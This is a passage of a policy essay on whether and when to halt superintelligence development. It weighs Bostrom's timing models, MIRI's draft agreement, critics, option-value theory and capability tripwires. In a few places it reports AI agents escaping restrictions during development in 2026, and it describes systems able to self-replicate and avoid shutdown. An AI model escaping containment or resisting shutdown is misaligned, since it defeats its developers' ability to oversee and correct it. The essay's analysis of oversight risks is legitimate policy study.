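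A halt would also hurt some people much more than others. Bostrom's formula for a single person, again with a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left nearly thirteen years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose from an early launch, and that governments that prioritize the worst-off should therefore prefer a shorter delay.

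A government could reduce some of the harm from a halt without developing superintelligence. If other medical research greatly reduced deaths from ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer. Bostrom imagines everyone becoming confident of a 90% cut in age-related decline within five years. Waiting fifty years would then cause no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now. MIRI's draft allows AI systems built for medicine, so researchers could still pursue this during a halt.

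### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more elaborate model with two stages. In the first, AGI does not exist yet and safety researchers have to practise on weaker systems. In the second, developers have AGI but have not deployed it widely. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the second stage, because researchers can then study AGI itself and use it to help them.

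In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, and more slowly after that. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after reaching AGI. At 20% the best pause is about nine months, and at 95% it is five years. Bostrom then also lets people choose when AGI arrives. At 20% or 50%, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to go straight to AGI and pause there instead of waiting five years to reach it.

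Most of this result comes from the windfall. On Bostrom's figures, the first 1.3 years with AGI cut the risk almost in half, a reduction that would take nearly thirteen years at the earlier rate. The windfall is a guess, because nobody has studied AGI yet, but it is a reasonable one, since researchers generally learn more when they can study the actual system.

The plan also requires AGI to be safe to keep while people study it. In Bostrom's model, the danger comes when developers deploy the system. But the AI agents that broke out of their restrictions in 2026 did so inside OpenAI, and Anthropic had a similar incident. If a system can escape during training or testing, a developer who has reached AGI may have passed the dangerous threshold before the pause begins. For this reason, MIRI could accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about mortality and still reject his advice.

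### What the critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says the paper shocked him because Bostrom had done so much to make people think about future generations. He suspects that considering only people alive today lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion while denying that he recommends it. Häggström's more important objection is that most people would not accept the bargain. He writes that the average person would probably think it mad to take even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

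Häggström also asks who has agreed to the risk. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would go a bit too far, since it would amount to a ban, so he proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a good demand, but the same reasoning applies to a halt. Under MIRI's draft, two governments could delay a possible cure for ageing for billions of people without consulting them.

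In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves these wishes out. Another critic argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity might have gone extinct long ago.

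Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one part of a complete view, not giving the view he would endorse all things considered. He also noted that governments spend far more on services for the living than on people who might exist in future millennia. One of his defenders added that birth rates are falling and that, in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. These observations suggest that most people care more about the living than about the distant future, but they don't support the model's assumption that people care nothing about whether humanity survives.

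### When future generations count

If future generations matter, the main question is whether humanity survives, though individual deaths during a halt are still terrible. The downside of waiting is then the chance that something other than AI destroys civilization before the halt ends. Bostrom took this view himself in 2003, when he showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

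In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese compares the two dangers. He guesses that an ASI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably final, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take about fifty years to solve. He calls both estimates very uncertain.

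For the other dangers, McAleese uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. Nuclear war and climate change each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. With other environmental damage and natural pandemics, the total is about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

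McAleese thinks the best argument against delay is the risk from technologies that don't fully exist yet, such as advanced synthetic biology and nanotechnology. If many people could one day build a weapon capable of ending civilization, humanity might need an aligned superintelligence to survive. He thinks governments should hurry only if such risks exceed about 1% a year. That threshold is high, because a 1% annual risk compounds to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century.

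These numbers can go into a model like Bostrom's. Let *s* be the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity, and suppose a successful superintelligence would remove that danger. The best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to *s*/(*s* + *r*). A starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year gives these results:

| Whose interests count | Yearly cost of waiting | Risk at launch | Best delay |
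|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today (Bostrom) | 2.5% die | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Future generations | 1% chance of another catastrophe | 9% | 17 years |
| Future generations | 0.1% chance | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Future generations | 0.003% chance | 0.03% | 71 years |

Counting future generations makes an even bigger difference for someone who starts from a 10% risk. In Bostrom's model, they launch at once, but they wait 22 years if future generations count and the other dangers total 0.1% a year. So, at least on these assumptions about safety progress, a reader who accepts only the moderate estimate of AI risk needs to care about future people to find MIRI's halt worthwhile, unlike a reader who accepts MIRI's 90%.

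Some people deny that taking the long-term future into account favours delaying AI. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes the usual argument that the longer suffering and shorter lives delay would mean for people today are negligible beside the loss of every future generation. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* says that AI that replaced humanity would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive now, but would not leave the future empty, because the AI systems would still exist. This persuades only someone who would value whatever those systems went on to do, and MIRI expects them to pursue goals that no human would care about.

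A halt could also change the other dangers. It would stop AI from becoming more useful to people who want to build biological weapons, and Scher and colleagues doubt that defences could always keep up with such weapons. But existing models would remain in use, and Bostrom warns that a pause would prolong the period in which people have to cope with them without help from better AI. Other technology would also keep advancing, so during a fifty-year halt people would have to cope with fifty years of advances in biology.

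### Why it might have to last decades

Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a long halt partly because no one knows how hard alignment is. They also argue that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would still need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. The proposed agreement would let leaders end the halt early if they later decided a shorter one was acceptable.

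MIRI's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says plainly that the monitoring regime behind a halt can't last forever, and that people will need some other way out. One hope is to make humans smarter, so that they can solve the alignment problem. Bostrom describes this, a little unkindly, as a plan for a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses. If it involved genetic changes made before birth, the first enhanced researchers would start work about twenty-five years after scientists learned to make the changes safely, and that alone would require a halt lasting decades.

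Scher and colleagues list several ways the halt might break down before then. A country outside the agreement could build ASI, or a member could run a secret project. Leaders who suspected a secret project would have to either risk letting it succeed or risk abandoning the agreement to build ASI themselves. Researchers might also find a way to build AI with far less computation than current methods need. Even with only a 2% chance of collapse each year, a halt would have a 90% chance of lasting five years but a 55% chance of lasting thirty. At 5% a year, the chance of lasting thirty years would be 21%.

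The draft makes a sudden collapse of the agreement more dangerous by letting owners keep their chips. A country that left could start a large training run quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling it, but chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. They admit that they may not have found the best balance. Bostrom similarly worries that if hardware and algorithms kept improving during a halt, AI could leap ahead as soon as governments lifted the limits. MIRI's plan restricts research to try to prevent this, so the longer a halt lasts, the more the plan relies on those restrictions, which are its most intrusive part.

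Bostrom also fears the opposite failure, a temporary halt that never ends. The people who decide are seldom very old or very ill, so waiting a few more decades would usually suit them. After those decades, a new group of fairly healthy leaders would have the same reason to wait. He thinks a halt is most likely to become permanent under an international body with wide discretion over timing. The council in MIRI's draft fits that description, because either the US or China could refuse to lift the halt.

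A fixed end date would avoid that trap, but it would force governments to end the halt even if alignment research had failed. Bostrom's own work suggests that it is better to tie the end of a halt to conditions than to a date. In one version of his model, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and learn from regular tests. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Governments would gain from testing only if they were willing to act on good results as well as bad ones.

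### Could AI shorten the halt?

A halt might need to last only a few years if AI could do most of the alignment research. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to automate this research and later disbanded the team. Automating alignment research is also a major aim of Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

In Bostrom's model, if AI helped cut the risk by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best delay from a starting risk of 50% would drop from 9.4 years to 3.9. If the model included future generations and a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe, the same change would shorten the best delay from 38 years to just over eight.

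Scher and colleagues accept that such a plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are today, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble" for two main reasons. First, the earliest AI systems able to do the research may not be good enough to solve the hard problems quickly, and building more capable ones brings the danger closer. Second, the plan requires either systems that really want to help or a way to get honest work out of systems that don't, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely. They add that no company has published a detailed plan.

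Scher and colleagues wrote this in November 2025, before Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers in August 2026. By that month, on Anthropic's own measure, its models were leading about a quarter of its AI research and development. AI is clearly becoming a useful researcher, which weakens the first objection but does much less to answer the second. Anyone can measure whether a program runs faster. But if an AI reports that it has found a way to align a superintelligence, people have to judge the claim without building the superintelligence, and they may be unsure about the AI that made it.

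MIRI's halt would allow part of this plan. Researchers could run thousands of copies of existing models on alignment problems without training anything stronger, and they would soon find out how much a 2026 model can contribute. Governments could end the halt years earlier if these models helped a great deal. If they helped very little, researchers would want more capable models, but the agreement would forbid training them.

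## Does the case for halting now depend on short timelines?

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2070 can agree with MIRI that nobody should build it with today's understanding of AI, and that a halt has to come before AI crosses the dangerous threshold. But to want the halt to start this year, they would also need to think either that their forecast might be badly wrong or that a halt gets harder to arrange the longer governments wait.

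### What holds for any arrival date

MIRI's warning about building superintelligence with current methods applies in any year. In late 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support for it. The statement also gave no dates, so people could sign it without having a view on timelines. Scher and colleagues present their draft agreement as one form such a ban could take.

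But people who expect superintelligence to arrive late can accept a claim that doesn't depend on dates and change very little. Researchers in 2070 will not be using the methods of 2026, so someone who expects superintelligence then could support a ban on building it with 2026 methods and do nothing differently for the next forty years.

Toby Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence without relying on short timelines. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that AI's ability to improve itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible. He also supports a verifiable deal between the US and China and other work that would be useful whether AGI arrived next year or after 2040. MIRI's halt is broader than Ord's moratorium because it would also stop companies from training general-purpose models only somewhat better than today's.

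The claim that a halt must come at some point before the threshold needs only one assumption about time, that alignment will take longer than capabilities. If AI will reach the threshold in five years and researchers need fifteen to solve alignment, a halt has to fill a ten-year gap. The gap is also ten years if the figures are forty and fifty, but governments could then wait until the early 2060s to start the halt.

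A later arrival would probably also shrink the gap. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese guessed that the risk falls by one percentage point a year, which would take it from 50% in 2022 to 42% in 2030, 27% in 2045 and 2% in 2070. McAleese treats superintelligence as what Nick Bostrom calls a step risk, meaning that the danger comes from a single event rather than building up over time, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. The date of that event matters mainly because of what people have learned by then.

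McAleese also gives a reason to discount the extra years. Alignment researchers have to guess which kinds of AI will lead to superintelligence, and their work may be less relevant if they guess wrong. They can be more confident in their choice as superintelligence gets closer. Forty years of research may therefore be much less useful if it starts too early. MIRI expects alignment to take generations, so it could argue that the problem would still be unsolved even if superintelligence arrived in 2070.

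### Where MIRI relies on nearness

MIRI relies much more on timing when it argues for acting now. In *The Problem*, it predicts a catastrophe "if smarter-than-human AI is developed this decade" and complains that the "fast pace" of AI has left governments and voters unprepared. It also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AI at his company's fourth safety level could appear between 2025 and 2028. Anthropic associates that level with systems able to copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely.

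MIRI puts the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term. This estimate is harder to separate from short timelines than the phrase "this decade", which a sympathetic reader could treat as shorthand for how little anyone will know about alignment by 2030. If superintelligence were due in 2060, governments that did nothing until the 2040s could still prevent it. The lack of an early response would make extinction that likely only if superintelligence were close, or if a late response had almost no chance of working.

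Scher and colleagues likewise warn that timelines "may be short", and that a few more years of progress like the last five might take AI well beyond human level. To people who would rather pause later, they reply that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set conservative limits. This reply doesn't mention dates, but it still assumes that one of the next few generations of models might be dangerous. If none of them could be dangerous, a conservative limit could be well above today's models.

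In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a quick response, partly because some researchers are increasingly worried that time is running short. They add, correctly, that people must be able to "act from a position of uncertainty" or they will never act. Homeowners do this when they buy insurance without knowing when their house will burn down, but they also weigh the premium against the chance of a fire that year. Similarly, the case for halting now still depends partly on how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon.

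### What a year of waiting costs

A simple model makes the same comparison for a halt. It is an illustration, with invented inputs, and doesn't come from MIRI or any other published source. It has four variables:

- *h*, the yearly hazard rate
- *p*, the chance that crossing the dangerous threshold is catastrophic if nobody halts AI in time
- *w*, the chance that people notice the threshold approaching and a halt comes in time
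- *c*, the cost of one year's halt, as a share of what a catastrophe would destroy

If governments wait a year, the added chance of catastrophe is *h* × *p* × (1 − *w*). If they halt now, they pay for one more year of the halt. Halting now is therefore better when

*h* × *p* × (1 − *w*) > *c*.

Suppose superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving in the next year and a 90% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, and a halt begun now has even odds of stopping it in time. Waiting a year then adds 5% × 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.25% to the chance of catastrophe. If a year's halt is only as bad as a 1% chance of catastrophe, governments should halt now. The total length of the halt doesn't affect the answer, because a halt begun now and one begun next year would both end when alignment is ready, so they differ only by the first year.

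When the hazard rate *h* is constant, the median arrival time is ln 2 / *h*. Halting now is therefore still the better choice up to a median of ln 2 × *p* × (1 − *w*) / *c*, which the table gives in years.

| Chance that crossing is catastrophic | Halt costs 1% a year, no chance of stopping in time | 1% a year, 80% chance | 0.1% a year, no chance | 0.1% a year, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62 | 12 | 624 | 125 |
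| 50% | 35 | 6.9 | 347 | 69 |
| 20% | 14 | 2.8 | 139 | 28 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 1.4 | 69 | 14 |

If halting means a loss of 1% a year, someone who accepts MIRI's 90% risk estimate and sees no chance of a warning in time should want to halt now even if their median estimate for reaching the threshold is 62 years away. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and sees an 80% chance that people will notice the danger in time should want to halt now only if their median is less than a year and a half away. Most of the disagreement over whether dates matter could therefore come from disagreement over alignment and warnings. People who are very pessimistic about both can honestly say that the date hardly affects their view, but it may greatly affect their listeners' views.

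MIRI's hints about timing imply that superintelligence has roughly an 8% to 11% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already. At those rates, someone who thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to cause catastrophe would halt now even with an 80% chance of a timely warning, because waiting a year would still carry a 1.4% to 2% risk of catastrophe. For someone who puts the likelihood at 10% and expects no warning, the risk from waiting is 0.8% to 1.1%, so the decision is close to a toss-up. The date matters far more to this person, and a forecast a few years earlier or later would change their mind.

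The choice of *c* matters as much as anything else. Setting it at 1% a year means that a century of halting would be as bad as the catastrophe. The earlier example of lost growth suggests a lower figure. In that example, a one-year halt lowered all later output by about 0.5%, so if output were all that mattered, the halt would lose about 0.5% of what a catastrophe would destroy. Most people would consider losing 0.5% of their income less than 0.5% as bad as dying, which lowers the figure further. Someone who cares only about people alive today and expects superintelligence to save their lives would choose a higher figure.

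Readers who give full weight to future generations can almost ignore timelines. If the main downside of delay is a 0.003% yearly chance of catastrophe from other existing dangers (the figure Ord's estimates imply), even the person in the bottom row with an 80% chance of a timely warning would want to halt now with a median arrival date about 460 years away. People should be suspicious of that result, because the same reasoning would justify halting almost any technology that carried a small chance of extinction. The reasoning also assumes that nothing lost during the halt matters compared with humanity's survival.

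The model overstates the case for a halt in one way, because it assumes that a halt starting today would work. If the chance of success were only 70% and a failed halt had the same downsides as a successful one, every figure in the table would fall by 30%.

### Is a 10% risk enough?

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify acting. They point out that governments routinely take strict measures, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

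This is a good argument against building superintelligence. If developers were certain to build it this year, *h* would be 1 and a 10% risk would outweigh a 1% cost ten times over. A halt that starts now is a different matter, because most of the 10% may lie many years ahead. In *The Problem*, MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that governments should assume a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a year. It would justify halting now if a year's halt cost 0.1%, but not if it cost 1%. (Hinton has also said that he actually thinks the risk is over 50%.)

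The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness. Most nuclear safety rules make reactors more expensive but let them run, whereas MIRI asks governments to stop frontier development. A society can accept strict rules to guard against a very small risk and still want stronger evidence before giving up a technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also objects that arguments from a "1-in-10" risk treat life without superintelligence as safe.

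A 10% risk can be enough to justify halting now, but only if the hazard rate is high or halting would sacrifice little. Scher and colleagues make their case depend more on timelines by arguing from a 10% risk instead of 90%.

### When the danger is not spread evenly

Assuming a constant hazard rate is convenient, but the rate probably varies. It could be almost zero this year and then rise steeply, or it could be high now and fall if present methods turn out to be a dead end. Whether to wait depends on the rate for the coming year, which can't always be inferred from a median date.

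Someone might give a 30% chance to the view that the hazard rate is already 10% a year, and a 70% chance to the view that nothing dangerous will happen before 2045. They would see only about a 25% chance of crossing the threshold by 2045, so their median date is later than that, and most people would say they have long timelines. Yet their hazard rate for the coming year is 3%. If they accept MIRI's 90% and give even odds of a timely warning, waiting a year carries a 1.35% risk of catastrophe, and they should want a halt now.

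The case for halting therefore requires only a substantial chance of early arrival, not a belief that early arrival is likely. Many people whose median estimate is in the 2040s should probably take MIRI's proposal more seriously than they do. They could also change their minds later. If ten years pass without trouble, the person in this example should lower their probability for the early view from 30% to about 14%. Their hazard rate would fall to 1.4%, and the loss from waiting another year would be about 0.6%. They would have wanted a halt in 2027 but would no longer want one in 2037, at least until 2045 came closer.

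In the earlier example with ten generations of models, each safe generation instead made the next one more likely to be dangerous. A quiet decade can therefore be good or bad news, depending on whether people were initially unsure how fast AI would progress or where the threshold was, and it would be reasonable to be unsure about both.

For someone certain that nothing dangerous will happen before 2045, the hazard rate today is zero, so waiting a year adds no immediate danger, whatever they think about alignment. They could justify halting now only if a later halt were less likely to succeed, which may be the case as chips spread and AI gets better at AI research. If each year of waiting cuts a halt's chance of success by two percentage points, it raises the risk of catastrophe by 2% × *p*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe without a halt. That is 1.8 percentage points for someone who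 puts *p* at 90%, but 0.2 for someone who puts it at 10%.

If halting loses 1% a year, the pessimist would still start now, eighteen years before the first possible danger. Waiting until 2045 would lower the later halt's chance of success by 36 points and so raise the risk of catastrophe by about 32 points, while the extra years of halting would lose about 18%. For the person at 10%, waiting would raise the risk by less than four points. They should start early only if a later halt's chance of success were falling by more than ten points a year.

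So MIRI's case can hold even for someone certain that superintelligence will arrive late, but only if they already share MIRI's view of alignment and believe that the opportunity to halt is shrinking fairly quickly. The figure of two points a year is invented, and the true figure may be lower if AI is late because algorithms are improving slowly. The loss also supports a halt only if no less drastic measure would preserve the opportunity.

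### Choices that cannot be undone

Economists have a theory about decisions in which one option is permanent and the other leaves people free to choose again. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) to analyse the development of wild land. Building a dam is a natural example of the permanent option.

Suppose a company wants to build a dam that would flood a valley. The dam is worth $10 million if the company builds it this year and $9 million if it builds next year. There is a 20% chance that the valley is worth $30 million in its natural state, and otherwise it is worth nothing. Scientists will know the valley's value by next year. Building now has an expected value of $10 million − 20% × $30 million = $4 million. If the company waits and builds only if the valley is worthless, the expected value is 80% × $9 million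 = $7.2 million.

If the company waited but learned nothing, its best choice next year would be to build anyway, for an expected $3 million. The information is therefore worth $4.2 million. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The theory seems to support MIRI. Crossing the dangerous threshold would be permanent, whereas governments could lift a halt. Someone who thought the harms and benefits of continuing were evenly balanced should therefore prefer to halt and learn more, even without knowing when superintelligence will arrive.

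The argument from irreversibility does require some chance that the next step will be the permanent one. If the threshold is twenty years away, training a slightly better chatbot in 2027 won't be that step, because governments could still stop after that model or any of the next ten. Someone who expects no superintelligence before 2045 loses options by waiting only because the window for halting is closing. Irreversibility makes a mistake more serious, but the chance of making one this year still depends on how likely AI is to cross the threshold this year.

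The costs of a policy can also be permanent, as the OECD points out. If a halt delays a cure by ten years, the cure will come too late for the people who die in those years. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares the work he did with Arrow to that of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who found a similar value in waiting before making an irreversible investment. A worldwide system of inspectors and chip tracking is partly an irreversible investment, so a cautious government could use the same theory to justify delaying it.

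A bigger problem for MIRI is where the information comes from. According to Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would learn about the consequences of development over time, whether or not anyone developed the land. He calls this "independent learning". If the company could learn the valley's value only by starting to build, waiting would be worth just $3 million, and the company should build at once.

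During a halt, researchers could learn only some of the important facts about AI. They could still study existing models and find out whether governments can trust one another's inspections, but they couldn't learn how a model ten times more capable behaves. Halting to learn is therefore useful, but less useful than it would be if all the important facts emerged without further AI development. It is also less useful in the view of people who think alignment research needs more advanced AI than in the view of those who, like MIRI, think the main gaps are in basic understanding.

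### Learning early or late

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this choice for a single AI lab. An extra month of research makes all later development safer, but the lab faces some danger during that month. If the lab pauses later, it may learn faster from better systems, but it will have faced the earlier dangers without that knowledge.

The paper calculates the value of a pause when the lab afterwards follows the same path it would have taken without the pause. Let *A* be the total hazard still ahead, *m* the fraction by which a month's research reduces it, and *w* the hazard during that month (not the *w* used above). The value of a short pause is about *mA* − *w* per month. In the worked example, the lab starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to *A* = ln 4 = 1.386. With *m* = 0.086 and *w* = 0.00235, a month is worth about 0.117.

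A 12-month pause counts as only 7.48 months, because there is less hazard left for research to remove as the pause goes on. It lowers the total hazard by 7.48 × 0.117, or about 0.875. The remaining hazard is 0.511, which means the pause nearly halves the chance of catastrophe, from 75% to 40%.

That rate of research progress is very optimistic. If a year's work removed 10% of the later hazard, the risk would fall only from 75% to 72% by the same formula. If it removed 1%, the risk would rise slightly, because the risk added during the pause would exceed the risk removed by research. MIRI's pessimism about alignment is thus a reason to prefer a halt that can continue until researchers succeed over a short pause.

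The formula doesn't include an arrival date, so a month's pause is worth the same whether the dangers ahead will take two years or twenty to arrive, as long as their total is the same. But the date does matter when a lab is choosing between pausing now and pausing later. If some of the danger falls in the next two years, only an early pause can reduce it. If none of it comes before 2045, a pause in 2044 would protect against as much danger as a pause now, and researchers would probably learn more from it.

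### If a halt can last only so long

The timing of a halt matters more to people who think its length is fixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the debate, describes a proposal called the Surgical Pause. It would save a short pause, for example six months, until just before someone builds dangerous AI, when alignment researchers would have the most advanced systems to study.

Suppose a halt can last five years, and each year reduces the risk by one percentage point if the halt happens early, but by three points if it happens just before the threshold. An early halt then reduces the risk by five points. A late one reduces it by fifteen, but only if people recognize the right moment and stop in time. The late halt is better on average if the chance of that is above one in three. It reduces the risk by an average of twelve points if the chance is 80%, and three if it is 20%.

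Most of this matters little to people with short timelines, because on their view now is close to the right time to halt. But for people who expect superintelligence in 2045, a five-year halt starting now would use up the available time on models that researchers will later consider primitive.

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers that Yudkowsky cited in 2017, rejects the idea that "pausing credit" is limited. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, she argues that pausing once would make it much easier to pause again, since governments would have built the machinery and people would have seen that it was possible. She thinks many people dislike AI but feel powerless to affect it, and that seeing institutions stop it would make them more willing to act.

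Readers of the essay disagreed about whether practice helps. One doubted that governments are better prepared for a pandemic now than in 2020, because opponents of COVID-19 measures have had years to organize. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while most people would barely notice a pause in AI research. A third gave about even odds that an early pause makes a later one more likely. There is little evidence for a firmer view.

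Another comment under the essay weakens the argument that a pause of fixed length should be saved for the right time. People usually say a pause can last only a few months because they are thinking of a single country or company, whose rivals would catch up by then. An international halt doesn't have that limit. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, and if the agreement could last for decades, there would be little sense in saving it for the right six months. The argument has more force against MIRI if a halt would end because it lost political support, rather than because rivals caught up.

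### How lead time brings the danger closer

Even someone who wants a late halt has to decide on it early. If the lead time is five years, a decision in 2027 produces a working halt in 2032. Putting off the decision until 2028 leaves governments exposed in 2032, when they could have been protected. An arrival date for superintelligence therefore counts as near if it falls within the lead time or a little beyond it.

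A person who is certain that AI won't cross the threshold before 2045 would need a decision by 2040. If AI could cross it ten years earlier than they forecast, they would need the decision by 2030, which is only a few years away even though their timelines are long.

Estimates of how long a halt would take to arrange vary widely. One of Grace's readers listed the steps as building support, working out how to track chips, negotiating, negotiating again after the first round fails, and then waiting perhaps two years for the agreement to take effect. Another thought the US government could get 80% of the way there quickly by ordering the big American companies to stop, and settle the details with China afterwards. Both could be right, since the first described a full international halt and the second an emergency measure that would last only until rivals caught up.

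Lead time also affects how much people can rely on warnings. A warning one year before the threshold is early enough for a halt that takes six months to arrange, but not for one that takes four years. In the next table, the time between the warning and the threshold follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two years, which is another invented figure. The last two columns again show the longest median arrival time at which halting now beats waiting, for a halt that costs 1% a year.

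| Lead time | Chance that the warning is long enough | Longest median, 90% chance of catastrophe | Longest median, 10% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 78% | 14 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 61% | 25 years | 2.7 years |
| 2 years | 37% | 39 years | 4.4 years |
| 4 years | 14% | 54 years | 6.0 years |

If a halt takes four years to set up instead of six months, someone who accepts MIRI's 90% estimate can support halting now with a median arrival date four times as far away. For them, slow diplomacy can justify halting now even without short timelines. The median that someone with a 10% estimate can accept also quadruples, but from a much lower starting point. Even if warnings were completely useless, this person would need a median of under seven years to support halting now. That is close to what Metaculus forecasters in the summer of 2026 expected for general AI, but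 far sooner than someone who expects a 2045 arrival would accept.

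## Is there a cheaper policy that copes as well with an unknown date?

Once MIRI's halt was working, it would give the same protection whenever superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. If superintelligence is two years away, governments have less than two years to get the halt working. If it is twenty years away, they have plenty of time, but the halt would block more than a decade of AI progress that would have been safe. An alternative would have to protect about as well as the halt in the two-year case and block less safe progress in the twenty-year case.

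### Building the off switch and waiting

MIRI recommends several steps that would not stop anyone from training a model. In an April 2026 summary of its research agenda, MIRI compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and finds the risk acceptable in only one, in which humanity builds the off switch and "then likely uses it" for a long halt. A government could build the switch and put off using it.

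The preparation would be fairly cheap. Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could begin today. They could locate the world's AI chips, fund research on chips that reveal what kind of work they are doing, test satellite inspections, open hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and get AI companies to brief them privately on their newest systems. The list also includes research on "trigger points" for safety measures, which is a little surprising because Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone would recognize the right moment.

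Scher and colleagues also describe how their agreement might grow in six stages, though they call this a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

1. The US and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs.
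3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Companies could keep training larger models throughout the first three stages. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to a channel somewhat like the one in stage two. The staged approach is sensible if superintelligence is twenty years away, and hardly anyone loses anything before stage four. If it is two years away, governments would have to complete three stages of confidence-building within months.

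MIRI accepts these steps but doesn't concede that governments can prepare now and halt when they see the danger. Scher and colleagues start with the easier measures because governments won't yet agree to the harder ones, and they would move from one stage to the next as political will grows, not as AI reaches some level of capability. They still want conservative limits as soon as possible, because they don't trust anyone to predict the danger in time.

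But a working off switch weakens the case for halting now. If it cut the lead time from four years to six months, then by the break-even calculation above, someone who accepts MIRI's 90% risk estimate should favor halting now only if their median arrival time is under 14 years, instead of under 54. MIRI's hints about timing imply a median well below 14 years, so MIRI would still favor halting now. Someone who shares its view of alignment but expects superintelligence in 2045 could build the switch and wait. The calculation assumes that governments would use the switch when a warning came.

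### Stopping at a measured level

Governments might be more likely to act if they had agreed beforehand what would make them do it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, discusses similar commitments by AI developers. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if its AI gains a certain capability, or "tripwire", and to delay the AI if those protections aren't ready. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind.

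Karnofsky suggests six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, one concerns mass persuasion, and one is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. He looked for capabilities that, without protections, would have a real chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. In principle, he wants the protections to prevent more damage than they cause, counting the benefits people lose when AI is delayed. MIRI's proposal does not set a comparable test for its halt.

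He pairs the tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, the AI would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could show that the AI lacked the dangerous capability, so the developer should arguably assume the AI had it.

This policy gives up very little if superintelligence is twenty years away, because developers carry on as usual until a model reaches a tripwire. If it is two years away, the policy works only if the protections are ready. Karnofsky wants a strong plan for preventing AI from turning on its developers, or for detecting it if it does, ideally a plan that most alignment researchers accept. He says it isn't clear how or when that will be possible. A company that built AI able to automate AI research and then kept its promise strictly might therefore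 have to stop for years. The pause would closely resemble MIRI's halt, except that the company's competitors could keep going.

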